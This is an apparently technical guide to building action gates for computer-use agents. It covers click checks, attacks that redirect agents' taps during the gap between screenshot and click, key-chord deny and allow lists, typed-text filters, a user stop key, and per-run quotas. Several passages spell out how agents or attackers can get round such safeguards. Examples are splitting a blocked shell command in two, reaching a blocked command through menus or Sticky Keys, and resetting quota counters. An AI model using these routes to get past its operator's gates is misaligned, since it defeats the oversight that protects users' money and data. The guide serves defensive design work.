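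Refusing a click requires one more exchange with the model. If that takes 7 seconds and restoring a wrongly deleted message takes an hour, snapping is worthwhile only when it picks the wrong control in fewer than $7/3600$ of near misses, or about one in 500. The limit is much higher for controls whose effects are easy to undo, such as a tab or a menu.

Snapping a click to a nearby control is reasonable if only one control is within reach and a mistake would be trivial. Otherwise, the gate should block the click and return a list of nearby controls to the model. If the gate does snap the click, it should rerun its rules on the new target, log the original and adjusted points, and identify the clicked control in its response to the model.

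AutoControl also returns the centre when the click is already inside a control. That suits buttons but not large controls where the exact position matters. A click near the end of a slider would move to the middle, and a click on the last line of a text box would put the cursor somewhere else.

### The check-to-click gap

The check-to-click gap is the time between checking an action against the screen and carrying it out. If the only check is the model's reading of the screenshot, the gap includes the time the model takes to produce an action. During that time a window can move, a dialog can open, or an advertisement can load and push a button down the page.

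Most of these changes are accidents. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent on a phone that is about to tap "send" when a call comes in, so its tap answers the call. But the paper mainly studies what happens when someone causes the change on purpose.

Their attacker controls one ordinary-looking app on the same Android phone as the agent. The app has none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous, such as those for sending texts or reading contacts. It can't access the agent's prompts, model or network traffic, but it can draw its own window and bring another app to the front, which Android normally lets apps do. The attacker can also study the agent in advance on a similar phone.

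Qian and colleagues tested six open-source agents on 15 harmful outcomes, including sending a text, installing an app and making a purchase. The average time from observation to action ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task. Redirecting a single tap worked every time, but some outcomes took several redirected taps. All six agents could be led to at least 10 of the outcomes, and two of them to all 15.

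Confirmation dialogs gave only partial protection. The agents rejected an unexpected deletion dialog in 59 of 60 trials, but when the attacker's app had first set up a plausible context, they approved the dialog in 34 of 60.

Android delivers a tap to whatever is at its coordinates, and the agents didn't check which app would receive it. Their reasoning was correct for the screen they had seen, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions or reasoning would find nothing wrong. Restricting the agents to certain apps made matters worse, because they noticed the wrong app only after the tap and then went straight back to the attacker's app, which allowed another attempt. That restriction depended on the agents' own reasoning. A gate that checked the front app at the moment of the tap should have refused the tap, unless the target app was also permitted.

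Qian and colleagues also found that safety measures that make an agent reason for longer give an attacker more time to act. Asking a person for approval has the same effect, and the person may take minutes to reply. The gate therefore has to repeat its screen checks after the approval arrives.

Desktop agents have a similar gap. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured a mean of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and click (range 3.18 to 13.23) over ten tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. Xu assumes an attacker who can run programs in the user's desktop session. When such a program put a window over a "Place Order" button during the gap, the window received the click in all 45 trials. An attacker with that much access could do serious damage without the agent, so the study's tests of defences are more useful than its attack results.

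On the web, the owner of a page can change it at any time. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built cases and five real websites. All ten failed on at least one type of change. They describe the failure as a change in what an action refers to. For an action $a$, a screen state $s_c$ when the agent looked and a state $s_u$ when it acted, the problem arises when:

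$$s_c \neq s_u \;\land\; \text{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \text{Bind}(a, s_u)$$

Here $\text{Bind}(a, s)$ is the control or value that the action refers to in state $s$. The formula has two conditions because screens constantly change without affecting the click. A clock update, for example, satisfies the first condition but not the second. A check for screen changes alone will therefore produce false blocks, and a check of the control alone will miss changes to the values around it.

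### Checking again just before the click

One defence is to tie each click to a control rather than a position. Hermes gives each element number a hidden token that belongs to one snapshot of the screen. According to Nous Research, if the agent uses a number from a snapshot that has since been replaced, the driver refuses the click as stale. Without the token, number 7 might refer to "Sign In" in one snapshot and "Delete account" in the next. Tying clicks to controls also helps when the layout changes. Jiang and colleagues found that agents that clicked page elements often withstood layout changes that redirected clicks at coordinates. These agents clicked the element if it was still there, and the action usually failed if it was gone.

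Clicks at coordinates need a comparison with the screen the model saw. Xu built one from three tests that run just before each click:

1. It compares a 160×160-pixel patch around the click with the same patch in the model's screenshot, using a standard similarity score, and refuses the click if the score is below 0.92.
2. It compares the rest of the screen and refuses the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed noticeably.
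3. It looks for new windows with titles that contain words such as "alert" or "warning".

Together, the three tests took less than 0.1 seconds. With Claude as the agent, they stopped all 180 attacks that used a visible window. Only the patch test caught the window over the "Place Order" button, because that window already existed in hidden form, so it did not count as new. The title test is the weakest of the three, since an attacker can choose a different title.

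Xu reports no false blocks in 30 harmless trials, but with so few trials the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, or 20 refusals in the invoice run's 200 clicks. The trials also ran on a clean Linux desktop. On a 1920×1080 screen, 0.2% is an area of about 64×64 pixels, so a small animation or a chat notification in a corner would stop the click. For a busy desktop, the operator could compare only the permitted window and rely more on the patch and the hit test.

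Jiang and colleagues' tool records changes to a page's elements, text and layout while the model generates its next action, ignoring purely cosmetic changes such as a new background colour. If it has recorded any change before the agent acts, it cancels the action and alerts the user. This catches a changed price that a hit test would miss. It will also cancel a click on "Save" if an advertisement changes elsewhere on the page, so it suits pages that rarely change better than news sites.

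Secure-CUA combines several of these checks. It compares the page address, the masked screenshot and the positions of the untrusted regions with those the model used to choose the action, both after locating the target and immediately before the click. It also repeats the hit test just before the click. If anything differs, it discards the action without sending any input and lets the model choose again from a fresh view. Each rejection counts toward the run's turn limit, so a constantly changing page can't keep the agent retrying forever.

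### What can still change

A short gap remains between the last check and the click. Jiang and colleagues put it on the order of a hundred milliseconds in their browser tool, and note that browsers have no standard way for an outside program to pause a page while it checks and clicks.

Shortening the wait before each click greatly reduces exposure to accidental changes. If each of the 200 clicks in the invoice run waits 6.51 seconds, the agent is exposed to unexpected changes for nearly 22 minutes in total. A gap of 0.1 seconds cuts that to 20 seconds. Those remaining seconds matter more if an attacker can time a change, since Xu notes that a new window takes only tens of milliseconds to appear.

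The operator can reduce this risk by removing other programs that could change the screen. Anthropic hides unapproved apps while Claude works and lets only one session control the computer at a time. The operator can go further by running only the accounting program in a separate virtual machine.

Some changes escape these checks even with no gap. In another of Xu's experiments, a change inside a web page put a transparent layer over the button and sent the order to a different address. Both screenshots looked the same, and Xu's three checks stopped only one of 45 attempts, which they caught because of an unrelated flicker. A hit test inside the page would probably have found the layer, but it wouldn't have helped if the attacker had left the button in place and changed only where the form sends its data.

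Values can also change while the control stays the same. In one of Jiang and colleagues' cases, the user tells the agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 while the model is processing. The "Buy" button keeps the same position and name. Clicking by element didn't help, and none of the agents' designs protected against such changes. A gate can reread the price just before the click, but only if its developer knew in advance that the price mattered and where to find it.

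A click can take effect even if it returns an error. If a browser operation fails partway, Secure-CUA records that it may have had an effect and shows the model the current page before the next step. Hermes's instructions likewise tell the agent to look at a fresh view before repeating a click whose effect the driver couldn't verify.

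## Blocking key chords and checking typed text

A gate checks a key chord against a list, but the same chord can be expressed in many ways. On a Mac, "cmd+shift+q" logs the user out. A model might also write it as "Shift+Command+Q" or "super+shift+q", or hold Command down in one action and press Shift+Q in the next. If the gate compared strings directly, the list would need an entry for every variant. The gate can more simply convert each key press to a canonical form, one spelling for all equivalent versions, and compare that with the list.

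### How a chord reaches the gate

Anthropic's toolset represents a chord as key names joined by plus signs. Capitalization varies in Anthropic's examples, which include "Return", "ctrl+s" and "alt+Tab". The toolset uses "super" for the Command key on a Mac and the Windows key on a PC. The command-line tool agent-desktop, which controls desktop programs, uses "cmd" or "command" for the same key and rejects "super" as an unknown modifier. Other programs use "meta" or "win".

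Ordinary keys have aliases too, such as Return and Enter, or Esc and Escape. The Mac key labelled Delete works like Backspace on a PC, not like the PC's Delete key. Letter case can also matter, because some drivers read a capital W as Shift+W, although agent-desktop ignores case. In many browsers, Ctrl+W closes one tab, while Ctrl+Shift+W closes the whole window.

The keyboard layout matters if the driver sends key positions instead of names. Microsoft's *Keyboard Filter*, the documentation for a Windows feature that blocks keys on kiosks and similar machines, explains that the keyboard sends a scan code identifying the physical key, and Windows converts it to a virtual key according to the current layout. The US position of Z is W on a French keyboard. If a driver uses US positions on a computer set to French, Ctrl+Z (undo) therefore becomes Ctrl+W, which can close a tab or window. A gate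 that checked the name "ctrl+z" would allow this, so the gate should check the virtual key that the current layout will produce.

Modifiers can also come from an earlier action. Anthropic's click and scroll actions have an optional argument for keys to hold during that one action, and a separate action holds a key or chord for up to 300 seconds. agent-desktop has separate commands for pressing and releasing a key, and in one of its examples the agent holds Shift while clicking two list items to select a range. The gate therefore has to track which keys are down and account for them when checking clicks as well as key presses. It should always allow a key-up, because refusing one leaves the key stuck.

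Keys can still get stuck. A user of TinyPilot, a device for controlling a computer remotely, reported one case in the forum thread *alt tab leaves remote system as if alt is still pressed*. If the next key were F4, the computer would receive Alt+F4, which closes a program. A person at the same computer can cause a similar problem by holding Ctrl while the agent presses W. The gate should check with the operating system which modifier keys are down just before each key press. Sending input to a background window also helps. On macOS 15 or later, Anthropic's office agent does this by default and generally waits while the user is typing.

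### Reducing a chord to one spelling

A short procedure handles most of these differences:

```
canonical(chord, held, platform):
    names = split chord at "+", trim spaces, ignore case
    refuse if any name is empty

    for each name:
        look up its standard name for this platform
        refuse if the table has no entry

    modifiers = modifiers among the names, plus held
    keys      = all the other names
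    refuse unless there is exactly one key

    return modifiers in the order ctrl, alt, shift, meta,
           without repeats, followed by the key
```

Suppose an agent on a Mac is already holding down "cmd" and now proposes "Q + Option + SHIFT", which doesn't include Command. The gate splits this into q, option and shift, and the table turns option into alt. It then adds the Command key, which the table calls meta, from the set of held keys. Sorting gives `alt+shift+meta+q`, which logs the user out without asking for confirmation.

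The procedure rejects a modifier pressed alone, which is useful on Windows because the Windows key alone opens the Start menu. The procedure also rejects "ctrl++", a common way to write the zoom-in shortcut, because splitting at the plus signs leaves an empty name. The table can give the plus key its own name, such as "plus".

The gate should send the canonical form to the driver, minus any modifiers that are already held down. If it checked the canonical form but sent the original string, the driver might interpret that string differently, for example by treating a capital letter as Shift plus the letter.

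Refusing unknown key names matters most for a deny-list. Without that rule, a chord that uses a spelling missing from the table would get past the deny-list, while an allow-list would still block it.

### Line breaks and other text that works as a command

Typed text can contain key presses. A line break in a string usually reaches the program as Enter, and a tab character as Tab. Enter starts a new paragraph in a word processor, but it often sends the message in a chat program and may submit everything entered so far in a form. If a gate blocks Enter in a form but applies that rule only to key actions, it would still allow the agent to type "480.00" followed by a line break, which may submit the form.

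The gate can split each typed string at its line breaks and tabs and check those characters as presses of Enter and Tab. Some programs write a line break as two characters, which should count as one press. The gate should refuse any other control characters, since ordinary text doesn't need them.

Even plain characters can act as commands if no text field has the keyboard focus. A space presses the selected button in many programs, and some web email programs use single letters to archive or delete messages. In the invoice run, the agent could confirm the payment with only a permitted key and one character of text, by pressing Tab until it reached "Confirm" and then typing a space. To prevent this, the gate has to check that an editable field has the focus before allowing any typing, as Secure-CUA does.

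### Sorting chords by effect

Grouping chords by what they do makes gaps in a list easier to find. Most of the entries below come from agent-desktop's list of blocked chords, Nous Research's shortcut table for its Hermes agent, and Microsoft's *Predefined Key Filter Reference (POSReady 7)* (2013), which lists chords that owners of shop tills could block.

| Effect | macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|
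| End or lock the session | Cmd+Shift+Q, Ctrl+Cmd+Q | Win+L, Ctrl+Alt+Del |
| Close a program or window | Cmd+Q, Cmd+W, Cmd+Option+Esc | Alt+F4, Ctrl+F4, Ctrl+W |
| Switch programs | Cmd+Tab | Alt+Tab, Win+Tab |
| Open a launcher | Cmd+Space | Win, Ctrl+Esc, Win+R |
| Delete | Cmd+Shift+Delete | Shift+Delete |
| Submit or send | Return | Enter |

Some of these chords cause the effect indirectly. Ctrl+Alt+Del opens a screen with options to lock the computer or sign out, and Cmd+Option+Esc opens the dialog for forcing programs to quit. Enter belongs in the last row only for some programs, so a gate may need different lists for different windows.

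Each platform needs its own list of blocked chords. On a Mac, Cmd+L moves the focus to the browser's address bar. If a model sends the same chord to a Windows computer, a driver that treats Command as the Windows key will send Win+L and lock the screen. Both chords have the same canonical form, `meta+l`. Linux is harder to cover in advance because the system shortcuts depend on the desktop environment and users often change them.

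### Two lists for the invoice run

Assume that the invoice run takes place on a Mac. A reasonable deny-list, in canonical form, might be:

```
deny:
  shift+meta+q            # log out
  alt+shift+meta+q        # log out without confirmation
  ctrl+meta+q             # lock the screen
  meta+q                  # quit the program
  meta+w                  # close the window
  alt+meta+escape         # open the force-quit dialog
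  meta+tab                # switch programs
  meta+space              # open the launcher
  shift+meta+backspace    # empty the trash
  enter                   # submit a form
```

The allow-list has one entry, `tab`. Both lists allow all 120 Tab presses in a correct run, so they differ only when the agent does something unplanned. Suppose the accounting program also has its own shortcut, Cmd+Return, for submitting a bill.

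| Proposed input | Purpose or effect | Deny-list | Allow-list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backspace | Correct a typing error | Allowed | False block |
| Cmd+A | Select a wrong entry to replace it | Allowed | False block |
| Shift+Tab | Return to the previous field | Allowed | False block |
| Cmd+Q | Quit by mistake | Refused | Refused |
| Cmd+Option+W | Close all the program's windows | Missed | Refused |
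| Cmd+V | Paste text the gate hasn't checked | Missed | Refused |
| Cmd+Return | Submit the bill | Missed | Refused |

The deny-list's misses are typical. Its author thought of closing one window but not of closing all of them, and blocked Enter without knowing about the program's own shortcut. Four modifiers can be combined in 16 ways, counting no modifier, so with about 80 other keys there are about $16 \times 80 = 1280$ possible chords. Each program can assign its own meaning to most of them, and an update can add new shortcuts.

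The allow-list's false blocks slow the agent down but are easier to fix. After a refusal, the agent can triple-click the wrong entry to select it and type over it. If refusals are frequent, the operator can add Shift+Tab, Cmd+A and Backspace to the list. Cmd+A and Backspace should be allowed only while a text field has focus, because in a list of bills they might select and delete everything.

An allow-list this short wouldn't suit a general assistant. Anthropic suggests keyboard shortcuts for menus and scrollbars that are hard for a model to operate with the mouse, and Page Down where scrolling doesn't work. An operator can't predict every key or shortcut the assistant will need, so a deny-list combined with approval for sensitive programs may be more practical.

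### What existing tools block

Nous Research says that Hermes outright blocks the key chords for emptying the trash, force delete, locking the screen, logging out and forcing a log-out. Its list doesn't give the keys, and the wording suggests that the list began on the Mac, so anyone running Hermes on Windows should test whether it blocks Win+L.

Other key presses in Hermes need the user's approval, given once, for the session or permanently. If nobody is available to answer, as in a scheduled job, Hermes refuses the key press. Each approval covers a kind of action, such as key presses in a background window, so a user who permanently approves key presses to allow Tab also seems to approve Cmd+W.

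agent-desktop publishes exact chords for its Mac users: Cmd+Q, Cmd+Shift+Q, Cmd+Option+Esc, Ctrl+Cmd+Q and Cmd+Shift+Delete. The list doesn't include the version of the log-out chord with Option added, which skips the confirmation. agent-desktop's guide to keyboard commands also gives Cmd+Q and the force-quit chord as examples to use, although the reference page lists both as blocked. An operator should send every blocked chord on a test machine, including once with the modifier held by a separate key-down, to find out what the tool really does.

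When agent-desktop blocks the quit chord (Cmd+Q), which closes whichever program is in front, it directs users to a separate command that closes a program by name. The gate can use that name to allow the agent to close a calculator but not the accounting program.

### Limits on typed text

Hermes checks typed text against patterns for dangerous shell commands. Nous Research gives three examples: downloading a script and running it immediately, deleting everything on the disk with administrator rights, and running a fork bomb (a program that copies itself until the computer stops responding). The patterns match particular spellings of a command, but the same command can be written in many ways in a shell.

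An agent can easily avoid such a check. Under Hermes's own instructions, an agent whose text is blocked should break the command up or reconsider. Breaking it up may be reasonable for a legitimate installation, since a person can inspect a downloaded script before running it. But an agent can also download the script with one command and run it with another, and neither command matches the pattern. It can even get a single command past the check by typing it in two halves before pressing Enter.

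In some programs, a gate can close that last gap by reading the whole line from the interface tree before it allows Enter, though it still wouldn't recognise every dangerous command. Hermes also tells its agent to use the separate shell tool instead of typing into a terminal window. Anthropic allows only clicks in terminals, so the agent can't type commands there.

Cua Driver instead lets the operator define what text is acceptable. Its sample policy limits each typed string to 500 characters and permits only the 95 printable ASCII characters, line breaks and tabs. In the invoice run, this policy would reject the supplier name "Müller" because of the "ü", but it would allow a line break that submits the form. It also allows key presses with any arguments, so it doesn't restrict key chords.

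A better rule for the invoices would allow accented letters and leave out line breaks and tabs:

```
- tool: type_text
  constraints:
    text:
      max_length: 60
      pattern: "^[\\x20-\\x7E\\x{C0}-\\x{17F}]*$"
```

A dollar sign at the end of a pattern means "end of the text", but regular expression engines differ on where it matches. In RE2, which Cua uses, it matches only at the very end by default. In Python's standard library it also matches just before a final line break, so `^[0-9.]+$` would accept "480.00" followed by a line break. A Python gate should use `re.fullmatch`, which requires the whole string to match.

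Cua also lets the operator list the permitted values of an argument. Its sample uses this to restrict which programs an agent can launch. The same kind of rule could limit key presses to a short list of keys. But these limits apply to every use of a tool, so the amount field and the supplier field would share one rule.

A custom gate can use the interface tree to apply a different rule to each field. It could require the supplier to be on the company's supplier list, and the amount to have two decimal places and be below 5,000. If the invoice total were 480.00, the gate would block 48000.00 but accept 840.00, because the typed text alone doesn't show that the amount differs from the invoice.

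### A stop key for the user

When Claude Code controls a Mac, it reserves the Escape key for the user. Pressing it in any program stops Claude's current action, unhides the user's other programs and returns control to the user. Claude Code also intercepts the key press so that it doesn't reach the program in front. Otherwise, a prompt injection could make Claude press Escape to dismiss a dialog, such as a warning the user needed to read.

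Many programs use Escape to close menus and cancel dialogs. When Escape is reserved as the stop key, an agent has to click "Cancel" or somewhere outside the menu instead. For most tasks, a stop key that works everywhere is worth this small inconvenience.

A developer who builds a similar stop key should block the agent from pressing Escape under any of the key's names. The stop-key listener also has to tell the user's key presses from the agent's, or the agent might stop its own run by mistake. Windows marks key presses that come from software, and a keyboard listener can read that mark. When the user presses the stop key, the driver should release every key and mouse button the agent is holding, so the user doesn't take over a computer with Shift stuck down.

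### Keyboard filters on kiosks

Companies had to restrict keyboards on shop tills, ticket machines and other single-purpose computers long before computer-use agents existed. Windows Keyboard Filter can block single keys and chords, including chords pressed partly on a physical keyboard and partly on an on-screen one. It adjusts to layout changes, so a rule for a virtual key still works after the user switches language.

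Microsoft's documentation is also a useful list of ways in which a key filter can fail:

- The filter doesn't load if someone starts Windows in Safe Mode, and Microsoft doesn't support it in remote desktop sessions.
- It can't block the Sleep key, and some keyboard software can stop it from blocking other keys.
- The numeric keypad has its own versions of keys such as multiply and divide, so each needs a second rule.
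- Sticky Keys, an accessibility feature that lets people press the keys of a chord one after another, can get around the filter.
- Pressing the breakout key five times opens the Windows welcome screen so that a technician can sign in. By default this is the left Windows key.

With Sticky Keys on, an agent could enter Ctrl+W by pressing Ctrl and then W in separate actions, and a gate that tracked only held keys would miss the chord. Pressing Shift five times normally brings up the offer to turn Sticky Keys on, and an agent could do this in one step because Anthropic's key action has a repeat count. A gate can prevent this by refusing modifiers pressed alone, but turning Sticky Keys off on the agent's machine is safer.

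Keyboard Filter might serve as a second barrier behind an action gate, but operators should test it with their own driver first. Microsoft lists physical, on-screen and touch keyboards as supported, but that doesn't establish whether the filter catches key presses generated by software. It is available only in the Enterprise, Education and IoT Enterprise editions of Windows. It is off by default, and enabling it requires a restart.

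Microsoft warns that blocking the Shift key with a keyboard filter stops people from typing capital letters, and that blocking Ctrl disables copying, pasting and saving. An action gate can avoid the first problem because it usually receives text and chords as different kinds of action. It can then refuse every chord with Shift and still let the agent type "Müller".

### Other routes to the same command

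A chord is usually only one way to give a command. According to Microsoft's 2013 list, blocking Alt+F4 doesn't stop people from closing a window with its Close button, an OK or Cancel button, or a menu. Blocking Win+R removes the shortcut to the Run box, but the owner also has to remove Run from the Start menu with a separate policy setting. Task Manager and screen locking need extra settings too. On Windows, a person or an agent can also press and release Alt to reach the menus, then choose a command with single letters, without pressing a listed chord.

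Some systems disable the command itself. Siemens' *Disabled Windows Shortcut Keys*, a help page for an industrial product, lists 16 chords that the product blocks in its most restricted mode. Ctrl+Alt+Del still works in that mode, but the product disables the buttons on the resulting screen. An operator can often do something similar for an agent, for instance by denying its account in the accounting program permission to delete bills. The restriction then applies whether the agent clicks, presses a chord or types text.

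Harmless inputs can also combine into a larger effect. In agent-desktop's guide, the agent opens a program by pressing Cmd+Space, waiting a fifth of a second, typing "TextEdit" and pressing Return. A text pattern would not flag the word "TextEdit". Blocking Cmd+Space prevents this, but the agent can still click the program's icon unless another rule blocks that too. Similarly, a single Cmd+V can paste thousands of characters that never passed through the gate's text check.

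A deny-list removes some of an attacker's convenient routes but leaves others open. It gives better protection against accidents. A model that presses Cmd+Q only because it has confused two programs probably won't look for the menu command after a refusal. The best chords to block are those that the task never needs and that do the most harm when pressed by mistake. Logging out ends the run, locking the screen leaves the agent waiting for someone with the password, and closing the window may lose a half-entered bill. The invoice run doesn't need any of these chords, so blocking them doesn't interfere with it.

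If the gate refuses Cmd+W, it could return a message that closing windows isn't part of this task and that the model should take a new screenshot. The message shouldn't list the blocked chords or suggest splitting the input into smaller pieces.

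## Setting quotas for a run

Unlike the checks on clicks and keys, an action quota depends on what the agent has already done. One run can have several quotas, each for a different problem.

| Limit on | Main purpose | Possible setting for the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Total actions | Stop loops and runs that have gone astray | 600 |
| Actions per minute | Give a person time to step in | One submission a minute |
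| Actions of one kind | Catch behaviour the task doesn't need | 250 clicks, no drags |
| Effects | Bound the number of payments, messages or deletions | 40 submissions, no deletions |
| Money | Bound the loss, or the bill for using the model | The invoices' total; $10 of model use |
| Elapsed time | End a stuck or forgotten run | 90 minutes |

A limit on what the agent can spend is easy to confuse with a limit on the cost of running the model. Many agent products offer a budget, but it usually covers only the model. A fraudulent £2,000 payment might take six actions and less than £1 of model use, so a cap on the model bill gives almost no protection against it.

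### Which rules a counter can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules this kind of gate can enforce. He considers a monitor that tracks a program's steps and stops the program just before a step that would break the rule. The monitor can use information about what has happened so far, but not about what will happen later or what the program would do in other circumstances.

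Write $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ for "the run $\sigma$ obeys the rule", $\sigma[..i]$ for the first $i$ steps of that run, and $\tau\sigma$ for a finite run $\tau$ followed by $\sigma$. A monitor can enforce the rule only if it can judge each run by itself and both of these hold:

$$\neg\hat{P}(\tau) \Rightarrow \forall\sigma : \neg\hat{P}(\tau\sigma), \qquad \neg\hat{P}(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i : \neg\hat{P}(\sigma[..i])$$

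The formula on the left means that nothing the program does later can repair a broken rule. The one on the right means that any run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps. "At most 600 actions" meets both conditions, because the 601st action breaks the rule permanently. "Every invoice gets entered" doesn't, because a run with invoices left might still enter them.

Schneider describes such rules as small machines that remember a state and permit only certain next steps. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, so the machine has to remember only whether a read has happened. A quota is about as simple:

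```
state:  n = 0
when an action arrives:
    if n < 600:  n = n + 1, then allow the action
    otherwise:   stop the run
```

Monitors running together enforce all their rules, so a developer can write each quota as a separate short counter. A tighter quota also enforces any looser one, but it may stop legitimate runs, and a quota of zero would block every action it counts.

Schneider also points out that the rule about sending messages works only if the monitor recognises every way to send one. A quota on submissions has the same weakness. If the gate counts only clicks on "Confirm", it misses submissions made from the keyboard.

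A monitor can enforce "no actions after 90 minutes" by stopping the program, but it can't guarantee that the work will be finished by then.

The memory can also hold details of earlier actions as well as a number. According to Basin (2012), a monitor can enforce history-based access control, where permission depends on earlier actions. For the invoices, the gate could store the supplier and invoice number of each submission and block any repeat of the same pair. That would catch a duplicate payment, which a count of 40 would miss.

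### Choosing the number from past runs

A perfect invoice run takes $40 \times 12 = 480$ actions, but real runs include corrections and extra dialogs. The best guide for setting the cap is a log of runs that a person has checked and found correct. Suppose ten such runs took between 486 and 548 actions. If the next run is of the same kind, it has about a 1 in 11 chance of being longer than all ten, so a cap of 548 would sometimes stop a correct run. A cap of 600 is 25% above the perfect run and nearly 10% above the longest logged run.

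The cap should grow with the size of the job. A cap of 600 actions for 40 invoices allows 15 per invoice, so a day with 55 invoices needs a cap of 825. The script that starts the run can count the invoices in the inbox and set the cap, but it shouldn't accept a count from the model.

Old logs can be misleading if an earlier cap cut the longest runs short, because those runs won't appear among the successes. The operator should separately check whether each run that reached the cap was stuck or just slow.

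Benchmark results suggest that a cap set too low stops an agent from finishing tasks it could otherwise complete. Li, Paik and Sui (2026), in *LocalLSTC*, tested a desktop agent on 369 Linux tasks with different limits on the number of steps, where one step is one decision by the model. Their strongest version completed 61.1% of tasks within 15 steps, 72.3% within 50 and 73.7% within 100. The gain from 50 to 100 steps is smaller than the variation between their two runs, so the higher limit may have done little except let failing attempts continue for longer.

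The right limit also depends on the task. In a version with a smaller model, Li and colleagues recorded an average of 14.3 steps for tasks in the image editor GIMP, or about 20 actions at 1.4 actions per step. Tasks that involved several programs averaged 36.1 steps, or about 47 actions at 1.3 per step.

### The largest loss a quota allows

A quota on total actions does little to protect money. Suppose the shortest way to make a payment in the accounting program takes 6 actions, and the program limits each payment to £2,000. With a cap of 600 actions, a compromised agent could make 100 payments, or £200,000. A separate quota of 40 submissions lowers that to £80,000. In general, with a total quota $Q$, at least $k$ actions per payment, a quota of $S$ submissions and a maximum of $v$ per payment, the loss $L$ satisfies:

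$$L \le v \times \min\left(S, \left\lfloor \frac{Q}{k} \right\rfloor\right)$$

The bound here comes almost entirely from the quota on submissions. The total quota would give a tighter bound only if it were set below 240 actions, but a correct run needs 480.

A quota on money can lower the bound further. If the 40 invoices total £31,400, the gate can keep a running sum of the amounts the agent submits and refuse any payment that would take the sum past that total. The gate has to read each amount from the form just before the agent clicks "Confirm", and the £31,400 total must come from a source that the agent can't edit.

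These bounds depend on some details of the accounting program. If it has a "Submit all" button, one click can make many payments, so a click quota no longer limits the possible loss. The agent's login also shouldn't have permission to change the £2,000 limit in the settings, because raising it to £50,000 would raise the bound from £80,000 to £2 million. The bound also covers only one run. If a scheduler starts five runs a day, the possible loss is £400,000 a day, unless the gate also keeps a daily count across runs.

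One fraudulent payment passes both the total quota and the submission quota. If the agent makes it in addition to the 40 real ones, the gate refuses the 41st submission, and someone may notice the unpaid invoice. But if a prompt injection makes the agent change the bank details on one of the 40 invoices, the agent still makes exactly 40 submissions and stays within the quota.

### Giving a person time to step in

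A person watching the run can stop a fraud only if it happens slowly enough. Suppose they need five minutes to notice something wrong and press the stop key. A model that puts all six actions of a payment in one batch could make a payment about every ten seconds, or about 30 payments totalling £60,000 in that time. If the gate requires at least 60 seconds between submissions, at most six payments can go through, totalling £12,000.

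The limit barely slows a correct run. At Xu's average of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and click, the 12 actions for one invoice already take about 78 seconds. An agent that batches its typing would be faster, so the gate would delay some of its submissions. After each delay, the gate has to repeat its screen checks.

The gate should measure the time since the last submission. If it allowed one submission per calendar minute, the agent could make one at 10:00:59 and another at 10:01:00.

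Time limits help mainly with runs that nobody is watching any more. In Cua Driver, a capability manifest can set an expiry time and an idle timeout, and bounded mode requires both. The example in Cua's documentation sets the expiry time to eight hours and the idle timeout to 30 minutes. Eight hours allows about 4,400 actions at 6.51 seconds each, so a run with that expiry time still needs an action quota. The invoice run should take about 52 minutes, so a 90-minute limit would be enough.

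The developer also has to decide whether a time limit should include waiting. In Docker's tool for running agents, the time cap described on the *Budget* page counts only the time agents spend working, so it doesn't run out while the user is away. That makes sense for controlling cost, but clock time is safer for security because an attacker can use a logged-in session no matter how long it has been idle.

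A run needs a longer time limit if people have to approve its actions. By default, Hermes waits up to 300 seconds for an answer about a risky shell command and blocks the command if none comes, according to Nous Research's *Security*. Waiting that long before each of 40 submissions would take 200 minutes.

### What existing tools limit

Cua says its policies don't limit rates, and its documented manifest format has no field for capping the number of actions. The scroll limit in its sample policy applies to each scroll, not to the total. A developer who uses Cua Driver therefore has to count actions in the application's own loop. That counter misses actions sent to the driver by other routes, such as the command line, so the agent shouldn't have access to them.

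LangChain, a library for building agents, comes closer to an action quota. A developer can limit calls to all tools together or to one named tool, for a single run or a whole conversation. By default, LangChain uses the "continue" setting, which blocks calls to a tool that has reached its limit but lets the agent keep using its other tools. LangChain can also limit calls to the model. *modelCallLimitMiddleware* lists the purposes of that limit as controlling cost, keeping tests short, stopping endless loops and enforcing usage policies.

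Limiting calls by tool name works well when each tool does one thing. If all clicks, key presses and screenshots go through a single computer-use tool, the limit can't distinguish a click on "Confirm" from a press of Tab. A quota on submissions therefore needs a gate that runs a hit test to identify the element under each click.

Docker's tool can cap a session's cost, its tokens (the units of text that models process) and its working time, but sets no limits by default. Models without a known price add nothing to the cost total, so a cost cap doesn't restrain an agent that uses one. The tool checks the limits only between turns, so a run can overshoot by the turn in progress. Docker recommends leaving some headroom. In *When the Docs Fall Short*, the blogger LinuxJedi describes a similar test with Claude Code. With a cap of $0.01, a request for a 2,000-word essay on bees cost about $0.08.

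An overrun of seven cents doesn't matter, but counting only between turns would be a serious flaw in a quota on payments. An agent with one submission left could submit five payments in a single batch.

### What to count

**Refused actions** should count towards the total quota, because otherwise an agent that keeps proposing a blocked action could run forever. Refused actions shouldn't count as submissions, because nothing was submitted. The gate should also count refusals separately, since frequent refusals are a warning sign.

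**Batched actions** should each count toward the quota. Synaptic, a small agent framework, counts tool calls this way, so three calls in one model response add three to the counter. Computer-use tools also need a rule for single actions that contain several inputs. A key action with a repeat count of 100 should add 100, or the agent could press Tab 60,000 times within a quota of 600.

Actions with **uncertain results** should count toward the quota as if they had succeeded. If the agent clicks "Confirm" and the program freezes, the payment may have gone through. The agent then has only 39 submissions left for what may still be 40 invoices, and a person has to check whether the payment went through before granting another submission.

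The gate should increment the counter and save it to disk before dispatching the action. Otherwise, a crash after the action but before the save would leave that action uncounted. Two agents working in parallel could also both read "39 of 40" and both submit, so checking the quota and incrementing the counter have to happen in one indivisible step.

### Resets and shared quotas

A quota only works if the agent can't reset it. Schneider requires that the monitored program be unable to write to the monitor's memory, so the counter needs the same protection as the policy file. But counters also reset for ordinary reasons:

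- In LangChain, the count for a run covers the tool calls since the last message from a person, according to LangChain's *toolCallLimitMiddleware*. If the user replies "yes, carry on", the count starts again. The count for the whole conversation doesn't reset.
- In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, the cost budget ignores what a resumed session has already spent, and the command that clears the conversation restarts it.
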